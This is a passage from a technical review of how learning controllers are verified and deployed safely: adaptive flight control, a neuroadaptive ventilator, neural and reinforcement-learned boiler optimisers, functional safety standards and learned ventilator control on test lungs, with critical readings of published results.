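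Suppose a controller contains an instruction to update a parameter if the error is outside the dead zone and the parameter is below its limit. The developer can report complete coverage of that decision after three tests. In the first, both conditions are true and the parameter changes. In the second, only the error condition is false, and in the third, only the limit condition is false, so the parameter stays the same in both.

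The three tests may have used only one or two values of the parameter θ. In the F/A-18's severe oscillation, the program cancelled the failure and then, two seconds later, doubled the failure's effect. It ran the same learning equation throughout, and only the value of θ changed. Tests could have covered all of the code without including the harmful value.

Wilkinson and colleagues suggest using automated analysis and formal proofs to check every path through the program, but they accept that this would not be enough. They call for two techniques that did not exist when they wrote. One would divide the possible learned values into groups within which the controller behaves similarly, so that one test could represent a whole group. The other would measure how much of the range of learned values the tests had covered.

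The number of combinations to test grows exponentially with the number of parameters. If each parameter's values were divided into ten groups, the simple version of the F/A-18 controller, with two parameters, would have 100 combinations and the full version, with four, would have 10,000. The F-15 controller's 23 weights would have 10²³. Unlike testing, a proof could cover many combinations at once.

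### Objectives for the whole system

Since checking the software alone cannot establish safety, Wilkinson and colleagues propose five objectives for the system as a whole:

1. Show during development that the learning and the control loop are stable and converge.
2. Check during operation that they remain so, and recover if they do not.
3. Let the adaptive part control the aircraft only when appropriate.
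4. Prevent unsafe jolts when it engages or disengages.
5. Prevent it from learning noise, or drifting away from a good solution when there is too little useful motion to learn from.

The objectives cover most of the problems NASA had encountered on the F-15, and some of the proposed methods are practical. For example, the controller can start learning before it takes control, so it already has a correction when it engages. But the first objective requires convergence, which the F-15's network had not achieved in flight.

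The F/A-18's roll oscillation would have been a hard test for the list. The methods proposed for the fifth objective stop learning when there is too little motion, but the aircraft was rolling and the error was real. For the second objective, the study suggests limiting the range of learned values. Allowing θ only to add damping would have stopped it from doubling the failure, but not from returning to zero, which is the correct value for an undamaged aircraft. To detect that problem, a monitor would have needed information that the aircraft was damaged.

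Wilkinson and colleagues expected certification to require a stronger safety argument for the system and more reliance on analysis, but no major change to the regulations. They warned that some of the necessary tools did not yet exist, and recommended trying the whole method on a real adaptive controller, through to flight tests. Two years later, *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems* (Nguyen, 2018) still had certification gaps as a main topic.

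## A ventilator controller with a stability proof, 2009 to 2011

While NASA was simplifying its flight controllers, engineers at Georgia Tech's aerospace school were designing a learning controller for ventilators. *Pressure- and Work-Limited Neuroadaptive Control for Mechanical Ventilation of Critical Care Patients* (Volyanskyy, Haddad and Bailey, 2011) describes a neural network that adjusts the ventilator's pressure to each patient's lungs. The design limits pressure and includes a proof of boundedness, though such a proof gives less assurance for a lung than for an aircraft.

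### Pressure, volume and stiff lungs

A ventilator pushes gas into the lungs under pressure and then lets it flow out. It can injure the lungs by inflating them too far or by using too much pressure, as *Optimal Determination of Respiratory Airflow Patterns Using a Nonlinear Multicompartment Model* explains. Too little breathing is also dangerous, because carbon dioxide builds up in the blood and the organs run short of oxygen. The carbon dioxide level depends mainly on minute ventilation, the volume of each breath multiplied by the number of breaths per minute.

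The simplest model treats the lungs as one balloon at the end of a tube:

airway pressure = resistance × flow + volume / compliance + baseline pressure

The first term is the pressure that moves gas through the airways, and the second is the pressure that stretches the lungs. The baseline pressure remains between breaths and helps to keep the airways open. Suppose the resistance is 10 cmH2O (centimetres of water, the usual unit of pressure) per litre per second, the flow is 0.5 litres per second, the compliance is 0.05 litres per cmH2O and the baseline is 5 cmH2O. At the end of a half-litre breath the pressure is

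10 × 0.5 + 0.5/0.05 + 5 = 20 cmH2O

If disease halves the compliance, the second term doubles and the same breath needs 30 cmH2O. A ventilator set to deliver a fixed volume would apply that higher pressure. One set to end each inflation at 20 cmH2O would deliver only 0.25 litres at the same flow, so at 12 breaths a minute the patient would get 3 litres a minute instead of 6. Either setting can become wrong when the lungs change, which is why an adaptive controller is desirable.

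Doctors already limit volume and pressure. Meuwese, Melkert and Jonkman (2026) write that uniform low limits have markedly improved outcomes for patients with injured lungs. They add that the risk of injury may also depend on the patient's respiratory compliance and on how pressure and breathing rate combine, so the best limits may differ between patients.

### A lung with several compartments

Disease can stiffen or block one part of the lungs and spare another, so Volyanskyy and colleagues used a model with several compartments. Hou, Meskin and Haddad (2014), in *Output feedback sliding mode control for a linear multi-compartment lung mechanics system*, set out a linear version in which every airway splits in two, so that two rounds of branching give four compartments. With one round there are two compartments, and their volumes x1 and x2 obey

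p = R0(x1' + x2') + R1x1' + x1/c1

p = R0(x1' + x2') + R2x2' + x2/c2

Here p is the applied pressure, R0 is the resistance of the shared airway, R1 and R2 are the resistances of its branches, and c1 and c2 are the compliances. Gas flowing into one compartment lowers the pressure along the shared airway and so slows the flow into the other. The resistances are typically two to three times higher when the patient breathes out than when the patient breathes in. The model of Volyanskyy and colleagues is nonlinear, so it can also represent a lung that stiffens as it fills.

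A ventilator can measure only the total volume. The controller therefore follows a pattern that a doctor specifies for the total, adjusting the pressure during both inhalation and exhalation. Chellaboina, Li and colleagues had earlier used adaptive control to bring a model of this kind into a repeating breathing pattern, in *Direct Adaptive Control for a Multi-Compartmental Model of a Pressure-Limited Respirator*.

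### How the controller sets and limits the pressure

The method comes from a more general theorem, which Volyanskyy, Haddad and Bailey, in *Neuroadaptive Output Feedback Control for Nonlinear Nonnegative Dynamical Systems*, published in 2009. It applies to plants whose quantities cannot fall below zero, such as volumes of gas or masses of a drug. Their example was a pump that delivers an anaesthetic. Volyanskyy, in *Adaptive and neuroadaptive control for nonnegative and compartmental dynamical systems*, a dissertation of 2010, used the same design to control lung volume. In its general form the command is

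command = limiting factor × (baseline command − network correction)

The network compensates for errors in the designers' model of the plant, which in a ventilator are mainly errors in resistance and compliance, without relying on averages from other patients. Sensors cannot measure every state of the plant, so the network also receives recent measurements and commands, which can be used to estimate some of the unmeasured states. The learning rule keeps the network's weights within a fixed bound.

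Two limits apply to the command. The first cuts off any value below zero or above a chosen maximum. A separate calculation estimates how much tracking error this cut-off has caused and removes that error from the learning signal. Pseudo-control hedging did the same job in the Georgia Tech flight controllers.

The second limit applies to the input added up over a recent period. This sum is the total dose for the anaesthetic pump and pressure multiplied by time for a ventilator, where the designers use the limit to restrict the work of breathing. Suppose the limit is 50 cmH2O-seconds in any five seconds, and the limiting factor starts to fall from 1 at 45. At 47.5 the factor is one half, so the controller halves the pressure, and at 50 the factor is zero.

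Pressure multiplied by time is only a rough measure of work, because work depends on how much gas moves. Holding 20 cmH2O for one second counts as 20 whether half a litre enters the lungs, which takes about 1 joule, or the tube is blocked and no gas enters. When the limit pauses a pump, the drug already in the body keeps working for a while, but a ventilator that applied the rule unchanged could cut a breath short and remove the baseline pressure as well.

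### Allowing for the patient's own effort

Many ventilated patients still make some effort to breathe, and Volyanskyy and colleagues included this effort in both the lung model and the controller. In the first example, if the patient's muscles supply 5 cmH2O, the ventilator needs to supply only 15.

A softer lung would look the same at that moment, because the required pressure would also be 15 cmH2O if the compliance were 0.1 instead of 0.05. Suppose the network adapts to the patient's effort as if the lung were softer, and a sedative then stops the effort. At 15 cmH2O and the same flow, the breath would reach only 0.25 litres until the network relearned. Measurements from a whole breath give more information than those from one moment, but they distinguish the two explanations reliably only if the model describes the timing of the patient's effort well.

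A controller that aims for a set volume also gives less help as the patient tries harder to breathe. Mireles-Cabodevila found this in ventilators with adaptive pressure control. Some let the patient take over all the work of breathing, while others kept a minimum level of help. If the patient is breathing hard because of distress, support falls when the patient needs it. A limit on the ventilator's work does not prevent this, because it sets a maximum but no minimum.

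### What the theorem guarantees

The 2009 theorem, proved with Lyapunov's method, applies if the plant starts close enough to the reference pattern and the weights start close enough to their ideal values. It guarantees that after some time T the measured output stays within a distance γ of the pattern, that the plant's quantities never become negative, and that the input always stays within both limits.

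The guarantee on the limits is the most useful for safety. The controller applies the limits after the network produces its correction, so they hold however badly the network learns.

The guarantee on tracking needs more assumptions. The designers' basic model of the plant must be stable without control, and the baseline controller must be able to make that model behave exactly like the reference. The unknown part must be bounded and depend on the plant's state and recent commands in a way that does not change with time. A network with one constant set of ideal weights must be able to approximate it throughout the region the plant visits. Lung resistance changes each time the patient switches between breathing in and out, so lungs do not easily fit these assumptions, and a proof for a ventilator has to cover the switching.

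Volyanskyy and colleagues set out to make γ "sufficiently small", but the theorem specifies only that γ is greater than zero and gives no value for it or for T. For a half-litre breath, a γ of 0.05 litres would allow an error of 10%, which a doctor might accept. A γ of 0.5 litres would allow anything from no breath to one twice the intended size. If T were two minutes, the patient would take 24 breaths before the guarantee applied.

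When the pressure is bounded, a lung's volume stays bounded whatever the network does. Hou and colleagues prove this for their linear model before they introduce a controller. The 2009 paper similarly observes that the limited input keeps its plant's state bounded and that the learning rule keeps the weights bounded. The reference pattern is also bounded, so the error between it and the state must be too. Boundedness is worth proving for an unstable aircraft, which can diverge if its controller fails. Since a lung under limited pressure will not diverge, the proof would help a doctor only if it showed that the error was small.

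### Simulations without a physical lung

Hou and colleagues later simulated an alternative controller on a lung model. Their simulations show what such a test involves, but they are not evidence about the neural network controller, because the alternative had no neural network. It used sliding mode control, which pushes the error towards zero with a correction that changes sign when the error does. Hou and colleagues wrote that the 2011 controller had dealt with uncertain lung parameters but not with disturbances, and that it needed estimates of all the lung's states.

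The simulation had two compartments, each with a compliance of 0.1 litres per cmH2O. The shared airway had a resistance of 9 cmH2O per litre per second and each branch had 16, and all three resistances doubled during exhalation. Inhalation took two seconds and exhalation took three, and the pressure could not exceed 19 cmH2O. These settings give a reference breath of about 0.3 litres, or 3.6 litres a minute, which is low for a resting adult, so the target was suitable for testing the mathematics but was not a realistic prescription.

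The controller followed the pattern when the lung filled and emptied twice as fast as the controller assumed, with a disturbance of up to 1 cmH2O from the ventilator. When the lung was half as fast as assumed, an error remained during exhalation. The ventilator would have needed suction to empty the lung on time, but its pressure could not go below zero. Such a lung still holds extra gas when the next breath begins. Hou and colleagues plot the error but do not give its size in litres.

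Nobody seems to have gone on to test the neural controller on the bench, in animals or in patients. Papers on related designs continued to appear, including *Adaptive sliding mode control for a general nonlinear multicompartment lung model* (2016), which added a limit on how fast the pressure could change. *Machine Learning for Mechanical Ventilation Control* (2021) tested a different neural controller on physical test lungs.

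Other kinds of automatic ventilation had reached patients long before. According to the review *The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation*, Laubscher and colleagues tested a controller that adapted to lung mechanics on six patients in the 1990s, and Arnal and colleagues later tested its successor on 243. A trial of *SOLVe*, another closed-loop system, used three animals with injured lungs and included a deliberate disconnection of the ventilator. The system kept each of its targets in range more than 75% of the time. The trial was small, but it tested the sort of event that a theorem about a lung model leaves out.

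### When the pressure limit prevents the target volume

The stiff lung in the earlier example needs 30 cmH2O for a half-litre breath. If the doctor has set a maximum of 25, the breath reaches only 0.375 litres at the same flow. The error is 0.125 litres in every breath, so any γ valid for this patient must be larger than that. The controller can satisfy the theorem while the patient gets 4.5 litres a minute instead of 6.

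Raising the rate to 16 breaths a minute would restore the 6 litres, but about 0.15 litres of each adult breath only fills the airways and exchanges no gas. Restoring the same gas exchange would take almost 19 breaths a minute, which would leave less time to exhale and may increase the risk of injury. The controller follows the breathing pattern it is given, so a doctor would have to decide whether to raise the rate. An alarm would need to report the shortfall promptly, since the pressure would be within its limit and the learning would appear to be working.

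### Sensor faults, leaks and sudden changes

Ventilators commonly calculate volume by adding up measured flow, so any error accumulates. If a sensor reads 0.01 litres per second too high, the calculated volume will be 0.6 litres too high after a minute, which is more than a breath. Resetting the total every five seconds would limit the error to 0.05 litres. The 2009 theorem allows for some measurement error, provided the error is a weighted sum of functions the designers know in advance. But its bound then applies to the measured volume, which may follow the pattern closely even when the true volume does not.

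If the volume sensor reads too low, the controller raises the pressure until it reaches the limit. If the sensor reads too high, the controller lowers the pressure and the patient gets too little air, which a maximum pressure can't prevent. A leak can have the same effect when the sensor is on the ventilator's side of it. If 0.1 litres of a 0.5-litre breath escapes, the controller records 0.5 litres but the lungs receive only 0.4. A runtime monitor could detect the leak by comparing the volume going in with the volume coming back.

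A cough pushes gas out of the lungs for reasons unrelated to their resistance or compliance. The network may still learn from the resulting error, as the F-15's network learned from stick movements too fast for any aircraft to follow, and the ventilator could then control the next few breaths incorrectly. Pausing the learning would help, but another part of the system would first have to detect the cough.

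Sudden changes in the lung are more serious, because the theorem assumes constant ideal weights. After such a change, the guarantee restarts only if the new errors are small enough for the theorem to apply. Adapting may also be the wrong response. Suppose a plug of mucus blocks one of two equal lung compartments. The total compliance halves, as in the opening example, and the measured pressure and volume may look much the same as if both compartments had stiffened. A controller that restored the half-litre breath would send the whole breath into the open compartment, stretching it to twice its usual volume. Someone needs to clear the blockage, and until then the pressure limit is the main protection for the open compartment.

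## Long-running and reinforcement-learned control of power units, since 2019

The Georgia Tech ventilator controller had a stability proof but apparently no trial on a physical lung. By contrast, engineers have run neural controllers for power units on working boilers, some for years, without such a proof. Tuttle, Vesel and colleagues (2019), in *Sustainable NOx emission reduction at a coal-fired power station*, report two years of closed-loop operation on a 490-megawatt coal-fired unit. They report 22.5% lower NOx emissions, an 87% reduction in high-temperature events, and a service factor (the share of time the system was switched on) of 86%.

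The unit was almost certainly Huntington Unit 2 in Utah. The same team, software and figures appear in Rocky Mountain Power's *STEP Program Status Report* (2020), which the electricity company filed with state regulators. The filing includes a University of Utah report with results for each quarter and load level, which show how the team arrived at the three figures.

### How the Huntington system chose its settings

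Like GNOCIS, the system used a neural network to predict NOx and an optimiser to search for better settings. *Long-Term Hybrid AI-Expert Combustion Optimization System* (Tuttle, Vesel and colleagues, 2020) reports more than 80 adjustable settings. The most important were the dampers and tilts that direct air into the furnace above the burners.

A genetic algorithm selected the network's structure by testing many candidates, keeping the best, and combining and altering them to produce the next generation. The network could switch to a different set of weights when the boiler moved into a different operating range. Before using the network, the team compared its predictions with those of three other kinds of statistical model. The system then retrained its networks as new data accumulated.

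In 2019 the team tried to account for coal quality, which no instrument measured as the coal burned. It trained a classifier to infer whether the coal was good, acceptable or poor from signals such as the electricity generated per unit of coal, and used a separate network for each class. This improved the accuracy of the NOx predictions by nearly 50% on two weeks of data not used in training. But the unit's behaviour changed after an overhaul in October 2019, and the team had not rebuilt the classifier by the time of the report.

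The optimiser used particle swarm optimisation, in which each "particle" is one complete set of trial settings. The network predicts the NOx for every particle, and the particles then move towards the best settings found so far. In the standard form of the method, the movement of each setting is

new step = w × last step + a × (particle's best − present value) + b × (swarm's best − present value)

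where w is a constant and a and b vary randomly. Suppose a damper is 40% open in one particle and its last step was 4. The particle's own best value is 50 and the swarm's is 60. With w = 0.5 and a = b = 0.75, the new step is 2 + 7.5 + 15 = 24.5, which takes the damper to 64.5. Overshooting the best known value lets the swarm search beyond it.

At Huntington the optimiser repeated this process several thousand times before choosing settings. Like the GNOCIS optimiser, the swarm could settle on a point where the network underestimated NOx. The search also had trouble settling in one region. Rocky Mountain Power dealt with this by adding rules based on what operators and combustion engineers knew.

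### What the three figures measure

| Published figure | What it compares | Other results from the same project |
|---|---|---|
| NOx 22.5% lower | The last quarter of 2018 with the period before the optimiser | 15.2% lower over all of 2018 and 12.3% lower over 2019 |
| High temperatures reduced by 87% | One month before and one month after a new control rule, for the average of the four hottest tubes | Time above the target for the single hottest tube roughly halved |
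| Service factor of 86% | Time with at least one part of the system on, in the last quarter of 2018 | All parts on for 65.5% of that quarter; at least one part on for 60% of the whole project |

The NOx figure is from the best quarter. The averages over longer periods are still substantial, but the team did not in any year meet its goal of keeping NOx below 0.19 pounds per million Btu at every load.

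The temperature reduction came from a simple rule, not from the neural network. Operators had been struggling with overheated steam tubes, so the team wrote a rule that tilted some of the air jets downwards in proportion to the excess temperature. Time above the target fell from 21.4 hours in a month to 2.4, a reduction of 89% (the published 87% may include an adjustment for operating time). The rule still helped the network succeed, because operators used the system more after it solved a problem they cared about. The service factor rose from 54% in the second quarter of 2018 to 80% in the third.

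In 2019 the service factor fell from 77% in the first quarter to 61% in the third as equipment deteriorated, and to 6% in the quarter of the overhaul. The 86% is therefore a peak. It occurred no more than 16 months after the system was first used, so the "two years" probably include installation and training.

### What the evaluation could not separate

The university's baseline ran from August 2015, when the unit returned from an earlier overhaul, to September 2017. The team compared NOx within 10-megawatt load bands, which was sensible because the unit later spent more time at low load, where it produces less NOx.

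But other things also changed. Engineers upgraded instruments in June 2017 and tuned the boiler by hand that summer, near the end of the baseline period. In 2018 the team introduced a rule-based system for blowing soot off the boiler's surfaces. Coal quality varied throughout.

Comparing periods with the optimiser on and off avoids some of these problems. NOx was 7.7% lower with the optimiser on in 2018, and 8.7% lower in 2019. These figures imply that the unit had improved even when the optimiser was off. If the 2018 service factor of 79.4% applied equally at every load, NOx with the optimiser off was about 10% below the baseline, which is roughly two-thirds of that year's improvement. The hand tuning may explain part of this reduction, and operators may also have kept some of the settings that the optimiser had found.

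The on-off comparison has its own bias, because operators often switched the system off when something went wrong. Lowering the tube temperatures, for example, required changes that worked against NOx reduction. Some of the extra NOx with the system off may have come from the fault rather than the lack of optimisation. The team could have reduced this bias by switching the system on and off on a schedule fixed in advance and recording every departure from it.

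The choice of baseline matters even more for carbon monoxide, a sign of incomplete combustion. Rocky Mountain Power reports a 67% reduction by 2019 at loads of 425 to 450 megawatts, from an average of 348 parts per million in April to June 2017. In the university's longer baseline, the average at similar loads was about 240 parts per million, and its 2019 figures show a reduction of about one-third. The combustion networks predicted only NOx. A fuzzy controller, which follows graded rules instead of exact thresholds, adjusted the excess oxygen and was mainly responsible for keeping carbon monoxide within its target range.

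The team also tested a separate neural optimiser for the cooling tower's 12 fans. A simulation predicted that it would save about 11% of the fans' energy. It ran in closed loop from late August to early October 2019 and saved 5.2% on average, which is still useful but only about half the predicted saving. The savings almost disappeared at high load, because the fans had to run near full speed.

### Planning for changing loads

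The Huntington networks were designed mainly for steady operation, but solar and wind power make coal-fired units change load more often. A setting that is best at a steady 300 megawatts may be wrong while the unit is increasing its output to 400, because the boiler's metal and brickwork take time to heat up.

Engineers from the same group therefore developed a system that plans a sequence of settings over time. Powell, Fry and colleagues describe its development for Unit 1 of the nearby Hunter station in *Deployment of Dynamic Neural Network Optimization to Minimize Heat Rate During Ramping*. They first tried the method on a simulated boiler that matched an existing boiler's specifications to within 4%, where it performed up to 4.58% better than the steady-state method. *Development of novel dynamic machine learning-based optimization of a coal-fired power plant* (2022) also tests the idea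 on a simplified simulation.

The team then compared ten methods of predicting NOx over 60 time steps. A recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier moments, was the most accurate and stable. At first the optimiser could only aim to reduce NOx, because the station had no reliable real-time measurement of its heat rate, the fuel energy it needs per unit of electricity. The engineers installed a grid of gas sensors to provide this measurement.

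The project ran from 2019 to 2023 and ended with a closed-loop system. Its final report, also titled *Deployment of Dynamic Neural Network Optimization to Minimize Heat Rate During Ramping*, reports that efficiency was about 2% higher than in unoptimised operation. NOx was at least 10% lower than with steady-state optimisation, and temperature stability improved by 12% on average. The NOx figure is the better test of the new method, because the efficiency gain includes whatever the old optimiser would also have achieved. By the end of the project, five other American units were using similar methods.

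### DeepThermal and reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The result is a policy, a rule that selects an action for each state of the plant. A program cannot experiment freely on a furnace, so DeepThermal uses offline reinforcement learning, in which the program learns from past operating records.

Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepThermal*, describe its installation at four coal-fired stations in China. They trained it on one to two years of data from each unit, with more than 800 sensors and about 100 controls in a typical case. After merging related signals, they had 100 to 170 measurements and 30 to 50 actions, recorded every 20 to 30 seconds. The reward was

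0.8 × combustion efficiency + 0.2 × NOx reduction

The program maximised the expected total of this reward, counting later rewards slightly less, while keeping the expected total of penalties below a limit. The penalties were for violating load, furnace pressure and temperature requirements.

The past data contained only what operators had done. To explore alternatives, the program learned a simulator of the unit, a recurrent network with linked parts for grinding the coal, burning it and producing steam. A policy trained on a simulator can exploit the simulator's errors, as the earlier optimisers could, so Zhan and colleagues added two safeguards.

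The first adds small random disturbances to the simulator's inputs. If the prediction changes a lot, the program discards it as unreliable. The second estimates how common similar situations were in the real data. If the estimated density p falls below a threshold, the program reduces the reward:

adjusted reward = reward / (1 + κ × (threshold − p))

With κ = 5, as in the benchmark tests, a shortfall of 0.2 halves the reward, which discourages unfamiliar actions without forbidding them. However, a simulator's predictions can vary smoothly and still be wrong in a well-recorded situation, for example because a sensor was faulty all year, and neither safeguard would detect that.

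The limit on penalties is also weaker than a physical limit because it applies to an average. If a policy has a penalty of zero in 99 situations out of 100 and 50 in the last, its average penalty is 0.5, which satisfies a limit of 1. Zhan and colleagues demonstrated the constraint on a standard benchmark, a simulated running animal with a limit on the force at its joints. That test shows that the mathematics works but gives no information about furnace pressure.

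DeepThermal worked in advisory mode, displaying each recommended value below the current one. Colours showed how far the operator's setting was from the policy's, not how dangerous it was, so a value could appear red even when the policy was wrong. Operators remained responsible for each change, although examining dozens of recommendations properly would take time.

Zhan and colleagues give detailed results for two of the four stations:

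| Station | Load | Greatest rise in combustion efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Nanning | 270 MW | 0.52 percentage points |
| Nanning | 290 MW | 0.31 points |
| Nanning | 310 MW | 0.48 points |
| Langfang | 200 MW | 0.65 points |
| Langfang | 250 MW | 0.56 points |
| Langfang | 300 MW | 0.51 points |

Zhan and colleagues estimate that an efficiency gain of half a percentage point would save a 600-megawatt unit more than 4,000 tons of coal a year. But each test lasted only one to two hours and compared the highest efficiency reached with the value at the start, so even an unchanged boiler would show a rise. If its efficiency varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the highest of 60 independent readings would be about 0.46 points above the average.

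Other measurements suggest that the improvement was not all noise. In the 200-megawatt test at Langfang, the exhaust gas cooled from 136.7°C to 128.1°C, so less heat was escaping up the chimney. But engineers usually calculate boiler efficiency partly from exhaust temperature, so the efficiency and temperature results are probably not independent. The tests are reasonable evidence that operators could improve combustion for an hour by following the advice. They are too short to show a yearly saving, or how the policy performs with unusual coal or a failed mill.

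The developers planned to retrain the policy every few months as equipment aged. Industry experts had approved the installed systems, but their approval does not cover a retrained policy.

### The aircraft auxiliary power unit

An aircraft's auxiliary power unit is a small turbine that supplies electricity and compressed air, mostly on the ground. In *Self-Learning Control System Concept for APU Test Cells* (2018), Ciobanu, Stoicescu and colleagues proposed a neural network to manage the unit's power and shorten its start, which can take up to five minutes. They built a test rig around a small turboprop engine and used its measurements to develop a simulation. They planned hardware-in-the-loop tests for late 2018 or early 2019 but reported no engine run under the network's control. They expected the network to make turbine overspeed impossible, but a simulation of normal starts cannot establish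 that. Despite the title, they intended to train the network in simulation and then export it as a program, so it would probably not have kept learning once in use.

### Functional safety and the separate trip

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. The International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for industrial plant, IEC 61508, grades safety functions from level 1 to level 4. For a rarely needed function, such as an emergency fuel trip, the probability of failure when called on must be below 1 in 10 at level 1 and below 1 in 10,000 at level 4.

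The 2010 edition has very little on neural networks. Its tables of software techniques list artificial intelligence for correcting faults as "not recommended" at levels 2 to 4, so a developer who uses it must justify the choice to the assessor. This does not ban neural networks in general. The larger obstacle is that the standard calls for developers to trace each part of the software to a requirement, which nobody can do for an individual weight.

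ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, deals directly with AI and classifies each use by the AI's role in safety and by how far existing methods can verify the technology. A network that decides when to shut off the fuel would be in the most demanding category. Networks outside the safety function receive less scrutiny, but the report distinguishes those that can still affect safety indirectly from those that are fully separated from it. The report offers guidance and sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have been preparing a further specification, TS 22440, to set them.

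A combustion optimiser does not have to meet the strictest safety requirements because a separate protection system trips the boiler. IEC 61508 allows the owner to treat the control system as not safety-related if it is independent of the protection system, but the owner may not then assume that the control system has dangerous failures less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. The protection system must be reliable enough to make the remaining risk acceptable.

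If the trip fails once in 1,000 demands and the control system causes one dangerous situation every 11 years, an accident should occur about once in 11,000 years. If an optimiser runs the boiler closer to its limits and causes one dangerous situation a year, the interval falls to 1,000 years, even though the trip is unchanged. The owner should therefore count the demands on the trip with the optimiser on and off. The published results from Huntington and DeepThermal cover emissions, efficiency and temperatures, so they do not show whether optimisation changes the number of demands.

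The trip must also be independent of the optimiser in practice. If both use the same oxygen sensor, one fault can produce a bad setting and prevent the trip from detecting it. The network's computer should not be able to change the trip's limits. At Huntington, upgrading the control system temporarily broke its connection to the optimiser. That fault would be harmless if the boiler kept safe settings without the optimiser, but engineers need to test this for each installation.

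Even an independent trip does not detect slow damage. Operators noticed Huntington's overheated tubes because the tubes had temperature sensors, and the team could then write a rule. For corrosion that no sensor measures, the evidence would have to come from inspecting the tubes over several years and comparing them with those of a similar unit run without an optimiser.

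## Learned ventilator controllers on test lungs, since 2021

DeepThermal learned from operating records because nobody can experiment freely on a working furnace. Researchers can experiment more freely on a test lung, since a bad command injures no one. In *Machine Learning for Mechanical Ventilation Control*, Suo and colleagues at Google and Princeton University used ten ventilators, each connected to a test lung, to train a neural network that corrects a PID controller. The network's weights stay fixed in use, so the study tests whether a network trained beforehand can control different kinds of lung. It gives no evidence about online learning.

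### Exploring around a PID controller

The ventilators followed an open-source design from Princeton. A doctor specifies a target waveform for airway pressure, which climbs quickly to a peak when the patient breathes in and drops to a baseline when the patient breathes out. During inhalation, the controller adjusts a valve that can open by any amount. For safety, a simple fixed program controls exhalation.

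The test lung has three resistance settings (5, 20 and 50 cmH2O per litre per second) and three compliance settings (0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 litres per cmH2O), as an international ventilator standard specifies. The team used six of the nine combinations, those with the two lower resistances.

To learn how the lung responds, a program needs data from many different valve commands, but extreme commands could damage the equipment. Suo and colleagues started from a cautious PID controller and added random disturbances to its commands. In a quarter of the breaths, the valve opened much further than usual at the start, and the extra opening faded to zero within 1.5 seconds. The start of a breath is a good time for large disturbances because the lung is at rest and the pressure is about to change fastest. In the other breaths, the disturbance grew and then shrank during the inhalation, which helped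 to reveal the delay between a command and its effect.

Software stopped a run if the pressure or volume passed a limit, a tube came loose or the program fell behind, and a mechanical safety valve was the backup in case the software failed. Stopping is safe with a test lung, but a patient would need something else to take over the breathing.

### The learned simulator

The team next trained neural networks to simulate the ventilator and lung, with a separate simulator for each lung setting. Each simulator predicts the next pressure from the last 5 to 10 pressures and valve commands, which cover roughly 0.15 to 0.3 seconds. A separate network handles the start of the breath, where an error would affect all later predictions.

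The team held back a fifth of the recorded runs for testing. The simulator received the recorded valve commands but continued from its own predicted pressures, so its errors could build up. The third column below gives the average errors, beside the PID gains that worked best on the physical lung.

| Resistance (cmH2O per litre per second) | Compliance (litres per cmH2O) | Simulator's average error (cmH2O) | Best proportional and integral gains |
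|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 10 and 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 10 and 10 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 10 and 10 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.72 | 8 and 1 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 5 and 10 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 5 and 10 |

These errors are about 2 to 4% of a pressure of 20 cmH2O, and physics-based models of the same system had errors about ten times as large. But the test runs contained the same kinds of disturbance as the training runs, so the figures describe the simulator's accuracy near the PID controller's usual commands. Suo and colleagues chose this region because the system can behave chaotically at the extremes.

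### Training the correction

A controller trained on a simulator can exploit the simulator's errors, as the boiler optimisers could. The team reduced this risk by keeping the PID controller as a baseline and training the network only to correct the PID controller's commands, with a training setting that restrained the correction. This worked much better than choosing the controller that scored best in simulation.

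Because the simulator is a neural network, a program can calculate how a small change in each of the controller's weights would change the pressure error over a whole inhalation. It then adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error. Standard reinforcement learning methods estimate that direction from many trials.

Suo and colleagues compared their method with two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and DQN, but only in simulation. The final scores were comparable, but the team's method needed fewer than 100 simulated breaths for training, while the others needed tens of thousands. At three seconds a breath, 20,000 breaths would take about 17 hours on one real ventilator, and the team trained PPO 720 times to tune its settings. According to the paper's abstract, the new method outperforms reinforcement learning, which is true of its training efficiency but not clearly true of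 how well it controls the ventilator.

### Results against PID on the physical lung

The score in the physical tests was the average absolute difference between the target and measured pressures during inhalation, over six waveforms with peaks from 10 to 35 cmH2O. According to Google's 2022 article about the study, a network trained for one lung setting had an error up to 22% lower than that of the best PID controller for that setting, and when one controller had to handle all the settings, the network's error was up to 32% lower than the best PID controller's.

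The larger improvement in the second comparison makes sense because different lungs need quite different PID gains, as the table shows, so any single set is a compromise. A network can respond to recent pressures in more complicated ways than a PID controller can, so it can treat stiff and soft lungs differently with the same fixed weights.

The PID controllers were thoroughly tuned. The team tried 20 values for each gain and ran 2,400 trials per lung setting. That number is consistent with a search over only the proportional and integral gains, and the derivative gain was zero in all six of the best controllers. The team also chose these gains on the physical lung, using the same score as in the final comparison, while the network trained only in simulation. If anything, this favoured PID. The study doesn't show that the network would beat the ventilators used in hospitals, because every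 controller ran on the same open-source ventilator. Outsiders cannot modify or separately test the control software in commercial ventilators.

The single network's ability to generalise is less clear. One passage in the paper describes training on all six lung settings, but the appendix lists only the three with a resistance of 20. If the appendix is right, the tests at a resistance of 5 used lungs that were new to the network, which would be good evidence that it generalises. Otherwise, the network had already trained on a simulator of every lung in the test.

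### What the test lungs left out

Suo and colleagues call their work preliminary. They write that their settings do not represent newborns, children or patients who are not fully sedated, and that a real patient may cough, and their lungs may improve or worsen. Each physical test run lasted about nine seconds, on a test lung whose setting did not change.

The three omitted settings, with a resistance of 50, would have been harder because the lung empties more slowly. Resistance multiplied by compliance gives the time a lung needs to empty by about 63%, which is 2.5 seconds at the highest resistance and compliance. If exhalation then lasts two seconds, about 45% of the breath is still in the lung when the next one starts. The team treated each inhalation as independent of the previous breath, on the grounds that a long exhalation returns the lung nearly to its initial state. This assumption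 is fair for most of the six settings, but it would fail for a patient with badly obstructed airways.

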